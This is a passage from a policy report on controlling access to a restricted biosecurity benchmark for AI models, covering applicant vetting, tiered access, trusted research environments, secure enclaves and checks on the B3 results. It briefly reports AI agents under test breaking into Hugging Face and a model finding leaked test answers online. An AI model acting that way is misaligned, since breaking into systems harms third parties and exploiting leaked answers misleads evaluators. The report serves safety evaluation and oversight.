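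| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

These rules, including the extra vetting for the most hazardous set, apply to the answers. SecureBio decides separately who may have the benchmark. According to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request it. For the data behind its published results, SecureBio asks applicants for a track record in AI safety research, much as Ackerman and colleagues do for their full schema.

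The same person can easily qualify for the task list but not for a model with reduced safeguards, or the reverse. An engineer testing a new model needs all 542 prompts, but if the safeguards work, the model will refuse the first set and the engineer will see no answers to it. A virologist may need answers to questions like those in the second set but have no use for the benchmark. Someone with both the prompts and good answers is in a much stronger position than someone with only one of them, so a team should ask applicants for its task list whether they also have access to a model with reduced safeguards.

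Permission to see the prompts should not automatically include the results for each prompt, because anyone with both would know exactly where safeguards are weak. For one theme in the hazardous sets, most of the 52 models SecureBio tested answered every time. SecureBio reported this weakness but replaced the theme's name with a code.

An AI company that vets people before its model answers hazardous questions can't be sure that every other company will turn away the applicants it rejects. In SecureBio's test, the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they refused hazardous prompts. If only one team holds a task list, an applicant it rejects can't get the list from another team.

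SecureBio acknowledges that nobody has systematically deployed a system for AI biosecurity that verifies users through their institutions, although such systems operate in neighbouring fields. It lists uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent among the unsolved problems. SecureBio withheld some prompts during development, which gives it one way to check on recipients later. If a model does much better on the released prompts than on the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained on the benchmark, deliberately or not.

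### Checks that rise with the hazard

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data that could help train dangerous biological AI models. A policy article in *Science* set out the idea in February 2026. Most biological data would sit at level 0 with no restrictions, with stricter checks at each higher level. The proposal does not cover task lists, so the last column of this table is an invented adaptation.

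| Level | Proposed access control | What might sit there in a task-list project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with optional monitoring | The method, total counts and harmless headings |
| 1 | Managed access | Headings that a review withheld |
| 2 | Identity accreditation | A few sample tasks |
| 3 | Approval of the particular use | All the tasks under one element |
| 4 | Pre-screening | The complete ordered list with its queries |

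A scale like this discourages a team from treating access as all or nothing, and it lets a user start at a low level and move up. The hard part is assigning material to levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary because researchers still need to test which data make a model more dangerous.

They also want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because sharing the data quickly then saves lives. A task list has no exact equivalent, but an official investigating a model already in public use may need a decision on access within a day. The team should choose beforehand who can make that decision.

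### The scheme at IBBIS

In 2012, American advisers gave up on restricted release of the influenza papers partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing the details. By October 2025, researchers had built such a system for a Microsoft-led study that found a weakness in the software DNA companies use to screen orders. The researchers worked in confidence with those companies and others for ten months on a fix, and delayed publication in *Science* until the fix was in wide use.

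According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, handles requests for the researchers' sensitive data and code. The researchers sorted this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Applicants supply their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to what they will receive and includes a duty of confidentiality.

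This arrangement settles several questions that Ackerman and colleagues left open. It specifies which organisation judges requests and what evidence applicants must supply. It also allows for release once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the programme running, which is especially relevant to a team on a short grant.

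Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. However, the company helped design the scheme, and its account gives no figures on applications, refusals or waiting times and does not mention appeals. The scheme shows that a journal will accept tiered access, but it is too early to tell whether applicants get quick and consistent decisions.

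### Company programmes for biologists

The large AI companies vet biologists before giving them access to capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards. To do this, they have had to define vague words such as "trusted" in forms and contracts.

OpenAI has several access routes, and organisations that want to use its main models for biology apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The last requirement would also work well for a task list, because a reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the institution's long-standing work. The customer may use the programme only for approved purposes and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

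A second access route covers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States, and since 11 September eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds a separate plan for American university laboratories, with its own verification. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers and government partners access for defence against biological threats.

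According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood in late November 2026, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Vetted organisations can get Mythos, and life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had just enrolled the programme's first participants and was developing the programme with the US government.

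Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that it was making models and agents available to "trusted partners" to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The company counts more than 15 partnerships in the past year with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

All three companies vet people mostly through their employers, which is practical because an employer can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose. But a task-list team should not accept a company's approval in place of its own checks, because a scientist with a good reason to use Mythos for designing drugs may not need to read an ordered list of what an attack requires.

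### One malicious applicant in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people apply to see the task list and one of them means harm. Suppose also that the team's check stops 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. The team would turn away about 50 honest people and still have a 10% chance of admitting the malicious one.

A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against an applicant. Fewer than 2% of the people this check turns away would be malicious, so the team would be wrong to warn their employers or circulate their names. Admission is more informative, because passing the check lowers an applicant's chance of being the malicious one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

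The team can change the result by rearranging its checks.

| Arrangement | Honest people refused | Chance that the malicious applicant gets the list |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | 10% |
| Two independent checks, and applicants must pass both | 97 | 1% |
| One check, then an appeal that admits 80% of honest people and 10% of malicious ones | 10 | 19% |
| One check, but only for the 200 applicants who need the full list | 10 | 10% |

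The second row looks attractive only for its effect on the attacker, and it assumes that the checks are independent, which real checks rarely are. A reviewer impressed by an applicant's career will tend to be generous about the purpose and the need too. The third row assumes that everyone the team refuses appeals. The last row shows the effect of asking about need first. It assumes that the malicious applicant is among the 200 and that the other 800 can do their work with a less revealing version. Asking about need first spares 40 honest people without making the attacker's task any easier.

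All these percentages are invented, and a team will never know the real rate for malicious applicants because it will see too few of them, or none. It can estimate the rate for honest applicants by asking people it already trusts to submit ordinary applications, mixing these in with the rest without telling the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

### Insiders

The worst breach may come from somebody who passed every check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army research institute in Maryland, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters of 2001. There was no doubt about his identity or employer, he had a long record of research on anthrax vaccines, and his job required him to handle the bacterium. He also helped the FBI with its early analysis of the letters.

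There are serious doubts about the FBI's conclusion. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Some of his colleagues never believed he did it. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

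Even if Ivins was innocent, the letters contained a strain that laboratories used for research, so the sender may well have been another insider or someone who obtained material from one. A task-list team should plan for that possibility, but it does not by itself justify prying into everybody's private life. A panel that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records reported in 2011 that they contained behaviour that should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, had the Army looked. But excluding everyone with a psychiatric history would turn away many harmless people for each dangerous one.

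Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. The Reuters story in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* more cautiously mentions examples where Anthropic's systems could have been used towards weapons development, and notes that the claim met some scepticism. If Engadget's account is right, a scientific career is weaker evidence of good intentions than most vetting schemes assume, although a scientist whom a company flags may have an innocent explanation.

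OpenAI's contract for biology customers covers threats from insiders as well as outsiders. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A team that produces a task list could ask the same of any institution that receives it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as suspicious downloads shortly before somebody leaves a job.

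The people who compiled the list need vetting too, because they know more about it than any applicant will. A team that questions a professor who wants to read 20 tasks, but never checked the graduate student who wrote queries for 25, has overlooked the person with more access. The same rules should cover contributors from the day they see their first task, including what they do with their notes afterwards.

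### Applicants without a known institution

The 5% of honest applicants who are refused are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 honest applicants have no well-known institution behind them, and that this group receives 30 of the 50 mistaken refusals. Its refusal rate is then 30%, against about 2% for the other honest applicants. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, so a team should count refusals separately for each group.

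Company schemes already lean this way. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is for American universities, so a scientist at an equally good laboratory in Nairobi has to find another route. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Requiring an established record is also a problem because people may need access to hazardous material before they can build a record of handling it well.

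Excluding these applicants is unjust to them, and it also loses the help of outsiders, who are more likely than the experts who compiled the list to notice a missing task.

An established researcher can help by sponsoring a newcomer, which means vouching for them, explaining why the project needs the material and accepting some responsibility for how they use it. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for an ordinary subscription plan, though not for Mythos. It verifies the head of a university or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the laboratory's researchers. For a task list, each sponsor should vouch for one named person and one project, so that the team doesn't admit a whole laboratory after vetting only its professor. Sponsorship does little for people who know nobody in the field, but the team could first give them access to a less hazardous level, where they can build a record.

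Published criteria would help everyone involved. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough that reviewers treat similar cases the same way, and they cite the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as an example to avoid. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or obscure, or appeared to block unpopular lines of research. A task-list team will likewise be tempted to turn down critics of its methods or of a company that helped to fund the list.

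The criteria should state who decides, what evidence they want and how long they will take. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted search terms or sequences on the organisation's biology platform, says a review may take up to 30 days. That's slow, but applicants can plan around it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want researchers to be able to appeal to a neutral arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders. Under OpenAI's terms, the company alone decides on suspension. A team needs that power when a list is leaking and there is no time for a hearing, but the user should get one afterwards. In the earlier example, an appeal cut wrongful refusals from 50 to 10 but nearly doubled the malicious applicant's chance of success. The arbiter could reduce that danger by giving some appellants a less revealing version of the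 list, or supervised access instead of a file.

Finally, access should expire. Suppose 20 vetted users each have a 1% chance per year of leaking the list, deliberately or by accident. If they all keep access for five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If their access ends after one year and nobody replaces them, the chance is about 18%. A user whose project is still running can apply again, and the second review will be quicker because the team already knows them. But expiry only helps if users have no copy left when their access ends.

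## Storing the list, testing models with it and reporting the results

Before approving anyone, a team should decide whether users will get a copy of the list. It can send each vetted user a file, let users work with the list in a trusted research environment so that nobody takes it away, or run the test for them and return only the scores.

| | Sending a file | Trusted research environment | Holder runs the test |
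|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The holder knows who received the file, but not what they do with it | The system records every login and every test | The holder records what its own staff do |
| Onward sharing | Takes seconds, and only a contract forbids it | Users can pass on what they remember, but not the file | Users have only scores to pass on |
| Exposure of prompts to the model's provider | Every provider whose model a user tests online | Only providers that the holder lets the system contact | Only providers whose models the holder tests online |
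| Entry into training data | Through a provider, or through a stray copy on the internet | Mainly through a provider | Mainly through a provider |
| Withdrawal of access | Depends on the user deleting every copy | The holder closes the account | The holder declines to run the next test |

### The risk from 50 copies

Suppose that 50 vetted users each have a copy of the list, and that each copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that none of them leaks in the first year is 0.995 to the fiftieth power, or about 78%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. Over three years it rises to 53%, even though every user is quite careful.

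The other two arrangements reduce the number of copies. Suppose the holder's own system has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and each person who can read the list there has a 0.05% chance of leaking it, because the list is difficult to take off the system.

| Invented arrangement | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 users with a file each | 22% | 53% |
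| 10 users with a file each | 5% | 14% |
| 50 users in a trusted research environment | 3% | 10% |
| Holder runs every test, with five staff | 1% | 4% |

Cutting the number of files from 50 to 10 achieves most of the reduction and requires no new technology. In the last two rows, much or most of the remaining risk comes from one central system, so the holder has to protect it well. The security of hosted evaluation material is now a practical concern. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

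If a team sends out files, it can try to find out which copy leaked. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two methods for biological data that would also suit a task list. A watermark is a hidden identifier, such as slightly different wording in each user's copy. A decoy is a false entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, a bakery's task list might include a permit that doesn't exist, and if a stranger applies for it, the list has leaked. Watermarks may not survive editing, and the team has to keep decoys out of the scoring and stop honest users from wasting time on them. Both methods help only after a leak, though users who know about them may be more careful.

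### Trusted research environments

Health researchers already use trusted research environments for patient records. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) gives the example of Scotland's network of Safe Havens, where researchers can study a wide range of health records. In these environments, researchers send code to the data instead of receiving a copy of the data, and only results that somebody has checked may leave.

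Many of these systems follow a set of principles called the Five Safes, which cover people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The first two amount to vetting. "Safe data" means storing only what a project needs, so someone studying one element of the schema would get only the tasks for that element. "Safe settings" means a machine with no incoming internet connections and strict control over what users install. Some systems also publish a log of every analysis run on the real data. A task-list team could do the same if the descriptions in the log did not reveal the tasks.

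"Safe outputs" is the hardest principle to apply to tests of AI models. A checker can read a table of scores in a minute, but a test also produces hundreds of long answers, and the good ones may be more dangerous than the task list itself. The simplest rule is to let only the scores leave the secure environment.

Some developers will want to use the prompts to train a safeguard, such as a filter that recognises dangerous requests. The 2021 paper explains why they should not expect to take the trained filter away: a trained model is usually too complex to check by eye, and it may disclose sensitive data even if the checker sees nothing wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from exporting models trained on the most hazardous material.

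They also warn that running these environments well is expensive, and they want the US Congress to fund a shared one, which usage fees would then support. Their cost estimate includes enough computing power to train large models. Testing a model takes far less computing power, so a task-list team could probably rent space in an existing environment.

### Letting the holder run the test

SecureBio ran its own tests on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. It published scores, refusal rates and comparisons with human experts, so readers learned how capable the model was without seeing the restricted questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the later version scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test.

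Readers need the refusal rates to interpret such scores. On another of SecureBio's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test's questions. The older model would have looked more capable if a table gave only those scores, and ignorant if the table counted refusals as wrong answers.

This arrangement protects the list best, but the user has to trust the holder, because someone who sees only a score can't notice a badly worded prompt or question a harsh mark. Every developer with a new model also has to wait for the holder to test it.

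Developers complain that they can't fix a weakness if they don't know which prompts revealed it. If the holder shares those prompts, the developer may train the model to refuse them, and the next test will then show an improvement that may not extend to other wordings. The holder can avoid this by writing new prompts about the same weakness for the developer and keeping the originals for the next test.

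### Keeping prompts from the model's provider

None of the three arrangements protects the prompts from the company that runs the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that anyone who tests a closed model through its ordinary online interface sends the company the prompts in plain text. The company can agree by contract not to keep them and can switch off its logs, but the evaluator has to trust it to do both. Even an honest company might accidentally include the prompts in its training data.

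Leaks of this kind are common in tests generally. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Test material can also leak onto the web, where a model may find it during the test. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 cases in which the model had found unintended solutions to problems in a web-search test. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so a leak does not always distort a result much.

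A developer with B3, Ackerman and colleagues' set of bacterial prompts, could train a model on it by writing answers to the prompts or by training the model to refuse them. Ackerman and colleagues argue that developers cannot train models on B3 because the correct answers are not online, but they also suggest using the prompts that drew the most dangerous answers as a priority set for further training, and rerunning the evaluation before each new release. A team that did both with the same prompts would be testing the model on prompts it had already been trained on.

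An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it on its own machines without involving the provider. With a closed model, the evaluator wants to hide its prompts and the provider wants to hide the model. Trask and colleagues tried to satisfy both with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

First, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on. The company then loads its encrypted model, and the evaluator loads its encrypted prompts. The code runs only after both sides approve it. The enclave releases the results to the agreed side and then shuts down. If part of the code is a trade secret, its owner can hide that part, provided the software confirms that it uses only functions that can't send anything out.

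*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran GPT-2, a small public model, on a public set of biology questions, both harmless stand-ins for confidential material. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on such a procedure when neither had a secret at stake.

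The new pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on private prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and some concerned biological hazards. Staff at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on the same model.

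The design protects both sides as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave. Making all of the model's code open to inspection also proved too difficult, which AVERI knew and accepted. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and add that the largest models will need many linked machines. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, so a small team could not easily repeat the pilot for each model.

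An enclave would still be a clear improvement for a task-list team. A company can now read the prompts in its own logs, but with an enclave it would have to break into the system to get them. The enclave would not protect the answers once they reached the evaluator.

### The B3 pilot

Ackerman and colleagues tested B3 on a single model, which they chose partly because attackers could easily obtain it. They describe it as open source and comparable to leading closed models, but do not name it because it refused so little that publicising its results might help an attacker. The model refused about 8.1% of B3's 1,010 prompts, but the team had taken steps to keep refusals low, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. After removing refusals and nonsensical answers, the team had 942 responses to rate.

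Fifteen experts in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the responses through an online tool. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses, so each response had three to six raters on average. The tool assigned responses at random, which helps the statistics but exposes more of the list to each rater. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 117 tasks, a rater with 200 responses would have seen at least one prompt from about 85% of the tasks, and a rater with 400 would have seen one from nearly all. Assigning whole tasks to each rater would reveal less of the list, but a strict rater could then make a task look safer than it is.

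The experts scored each response on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and "safety". Despite its name, a higher "safety" score means more hazard, and a 10 means "definitely not safe". The average "safety" score was 3.43, so the experts were not very worried about a typical response.

The team then counted the responses that reached each of two thresholds, a lower one for cautious readers and a higher one for readers who will accept more risk. On the three ten-point scales, the thresholds are 6 and 8.

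| Measure | Share at or above the lower threshold | Share at or above the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| "Safety" (high means hazardous) | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| "Either": hazardous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| "Both": hazardous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Combined risk score | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The model's answers were usually right but often incomplete. Ackerman and colleagues turned the last three rows into letter grades and averaged them, which gave the model a B+ at the lower threshold and an A- at the higher one. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

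That conclusion depends heavily on the averaging. A response counts under "Both" only if it is hazardous, accurate and complete, and the combined score reflects much the same qualities. The two measures therefore largely overlap, and together they outweigh the less reassuring "Either" in the average.

### What outsiders can check

Readers can't see the prompts, answers or individual ratings, but they can check whether the published figures agree with each other, and some do. The 942 responses need not conflict with the 8.1% refusal rate on 1,010 prompts. A single run would leave at most 928 responses, but according to the paper, the team merged the responses from two runs and removed duplicates.

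The figures for "Either" are harder to explain. The paper gives an overall share of 47.6% at the lower threshold, but the lowest share for any of the nine categories is 75.9%. An overall share can't be lower than the lowest category share, so the two sets of figures must use different definitions, or one of them is wrong.

The paper's definition of "Either" counts a response only if it is hazardous or complete, and also accurate, so the "Either" share can't exceed the "safety" and completeness shares added together. The overall figure of 47.6% fits this definition, since those two shares add up to 60.1%. In every category, however, the published "Either" share is larger than the sum. The team may have also counted responses that passed on accuracy alone when it calculated the category figures, which would produce numbers of about this size. Readers would need the data to check this.

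If the category figures were right, "Either" would get an F at both thresholds, and both overall grades would drop to B- on the usual four-point scale.

Three smaller problems also need an explanation:

- The paper refers to 124 prompts above the lower threshold for the combined risk score, but 10.1% of 942 is about 95.
- The table for converting percentages to grades has separate columns for the two thresholds, and the published grades match it only if the column labels are swapped. With the labels as printed, the overall grades would be C and A.
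- The printed formula for the combined score multiplies two parts that can each reach 50, so a response could score 2,500 before adjustments, yet the thresholds are 55 and 70. Adding the parts gives a maximum of 100, and a response with average ratings would score about 35, close to the reported average of 32.8. The multiplication sign is therefore probably a misprint.

These errors don't show that B3 is a bad benchmark, and most may be slips in preparing the paper. Outsiders found them only because the team published so many totals. If the paper had given just the two grades, it would have looked more consistent but been harder to check.

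### How companies report restricted tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for company reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and these apply directly to secret tests. A good report gives the number of questions, who marked the answers and how far they agreed, which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, and how humans did on the same test. It also states in advance which scores would indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a detail is too hazardous to print, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

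The standard asks for one example question per test, with the sensitive parts removed if necessary. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found no such examples in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. One report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to make plans.

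A small change in a test's format can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Those models are now old, but the example shows why a report on a secret test should describe the format even if it omits the questions.

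The 2026 system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often state their main result as a judgement about a threshold. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the company treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but judges that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

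A judgement of this kind tells policymakers which precautions apply and gives attackers little useful information, but it does not show how close the model came to the threshold. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it is hard to be fully confident about the lower threshold, so it assumes as a precaution that the model has crossed it. The card may also discuss a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. That is reasonable for Anthropic, whose decision would be the same either way, but it leaves outsiders with less information for following the trend. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself.

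### Checking a test that nobody may read

The easiest way to settle the conflict over "Either" would be to release the ratings without the prompts. A spreadsheet with 942 rows of numbers, random identifiers and coded category names would contain no biology, and anyone could use it to recalculate the shares. The team would need to keep the key linking the numbers to the prompts as secure as the list itself.

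Readers can't tell from the numbers whether the prompts are realistic or the experts marked fairly. An independent auditor could judge both by reading a sample on the holder's premises, then publish a short statement about what they checked. The auditor must be free to publish bad news, and a task-list team can write that freedom into the auditor's contract. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The companies may behave better than their policies require, and some may have revised them since.

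A second holder would offer a stronger check than an auditor, because it could rerun the whole test with different raters. It could also take over if the first team broke up. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a related arrangement in which a trusted third party hosts both the model and the private benchmark, though everyone then depends on that party's honesty. The drawback of a second holder is that it creates another central copy. If each holder's system has a 1% chance of a breach every year, the chance that at least one is breached is about 2%. That risk is worth accepting for a benchmark that companies use to decide on releases, but probably not for a small pilot.

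Sealed copies guard against a different risk, that the team might quietly change the list after seeing the results. Before testing, the team can put the prompts and scoring rules in a file, add some random text and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody can work out the prompts from the code, but an auditor can later use it to confirm that the file is the original. This takes very little work, but it proves only that the list is unchanged, not that the list is good.

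A public tracker of total scores would let outsiders see how fast models are improving and whether one company lags behind. An attacker could also use it to learn which model helps most, and Ackerman and colleagues withheld their model's name for the same reason. For a closed model, the holder can delay publishing the score until the company has strengthened its safeguards. The company can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the tracker might report such models only as a group. Companies may also be tempted to publish only their best result. Trask and colleagues report that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A tracker for biological risk should record every version a company submits, because companies would be tempted to publish only the version that looks safest.

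Finally, the restriction itself needs scheduled reviews. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the board they propose for pathogen data revisit its rules regularly, because AI and biology are both changing fast. For a task list, once a year seems about right, with an extra review after any leak or major new model. The reviewers should be able to tighten the rules as well as relax them. For example, they could publish a few headings while moving users from files to a controlled system. If they keep a restriction, they should publish the date of that decision and a one-sentence reason, so that outsiders can see they reconsidered it.
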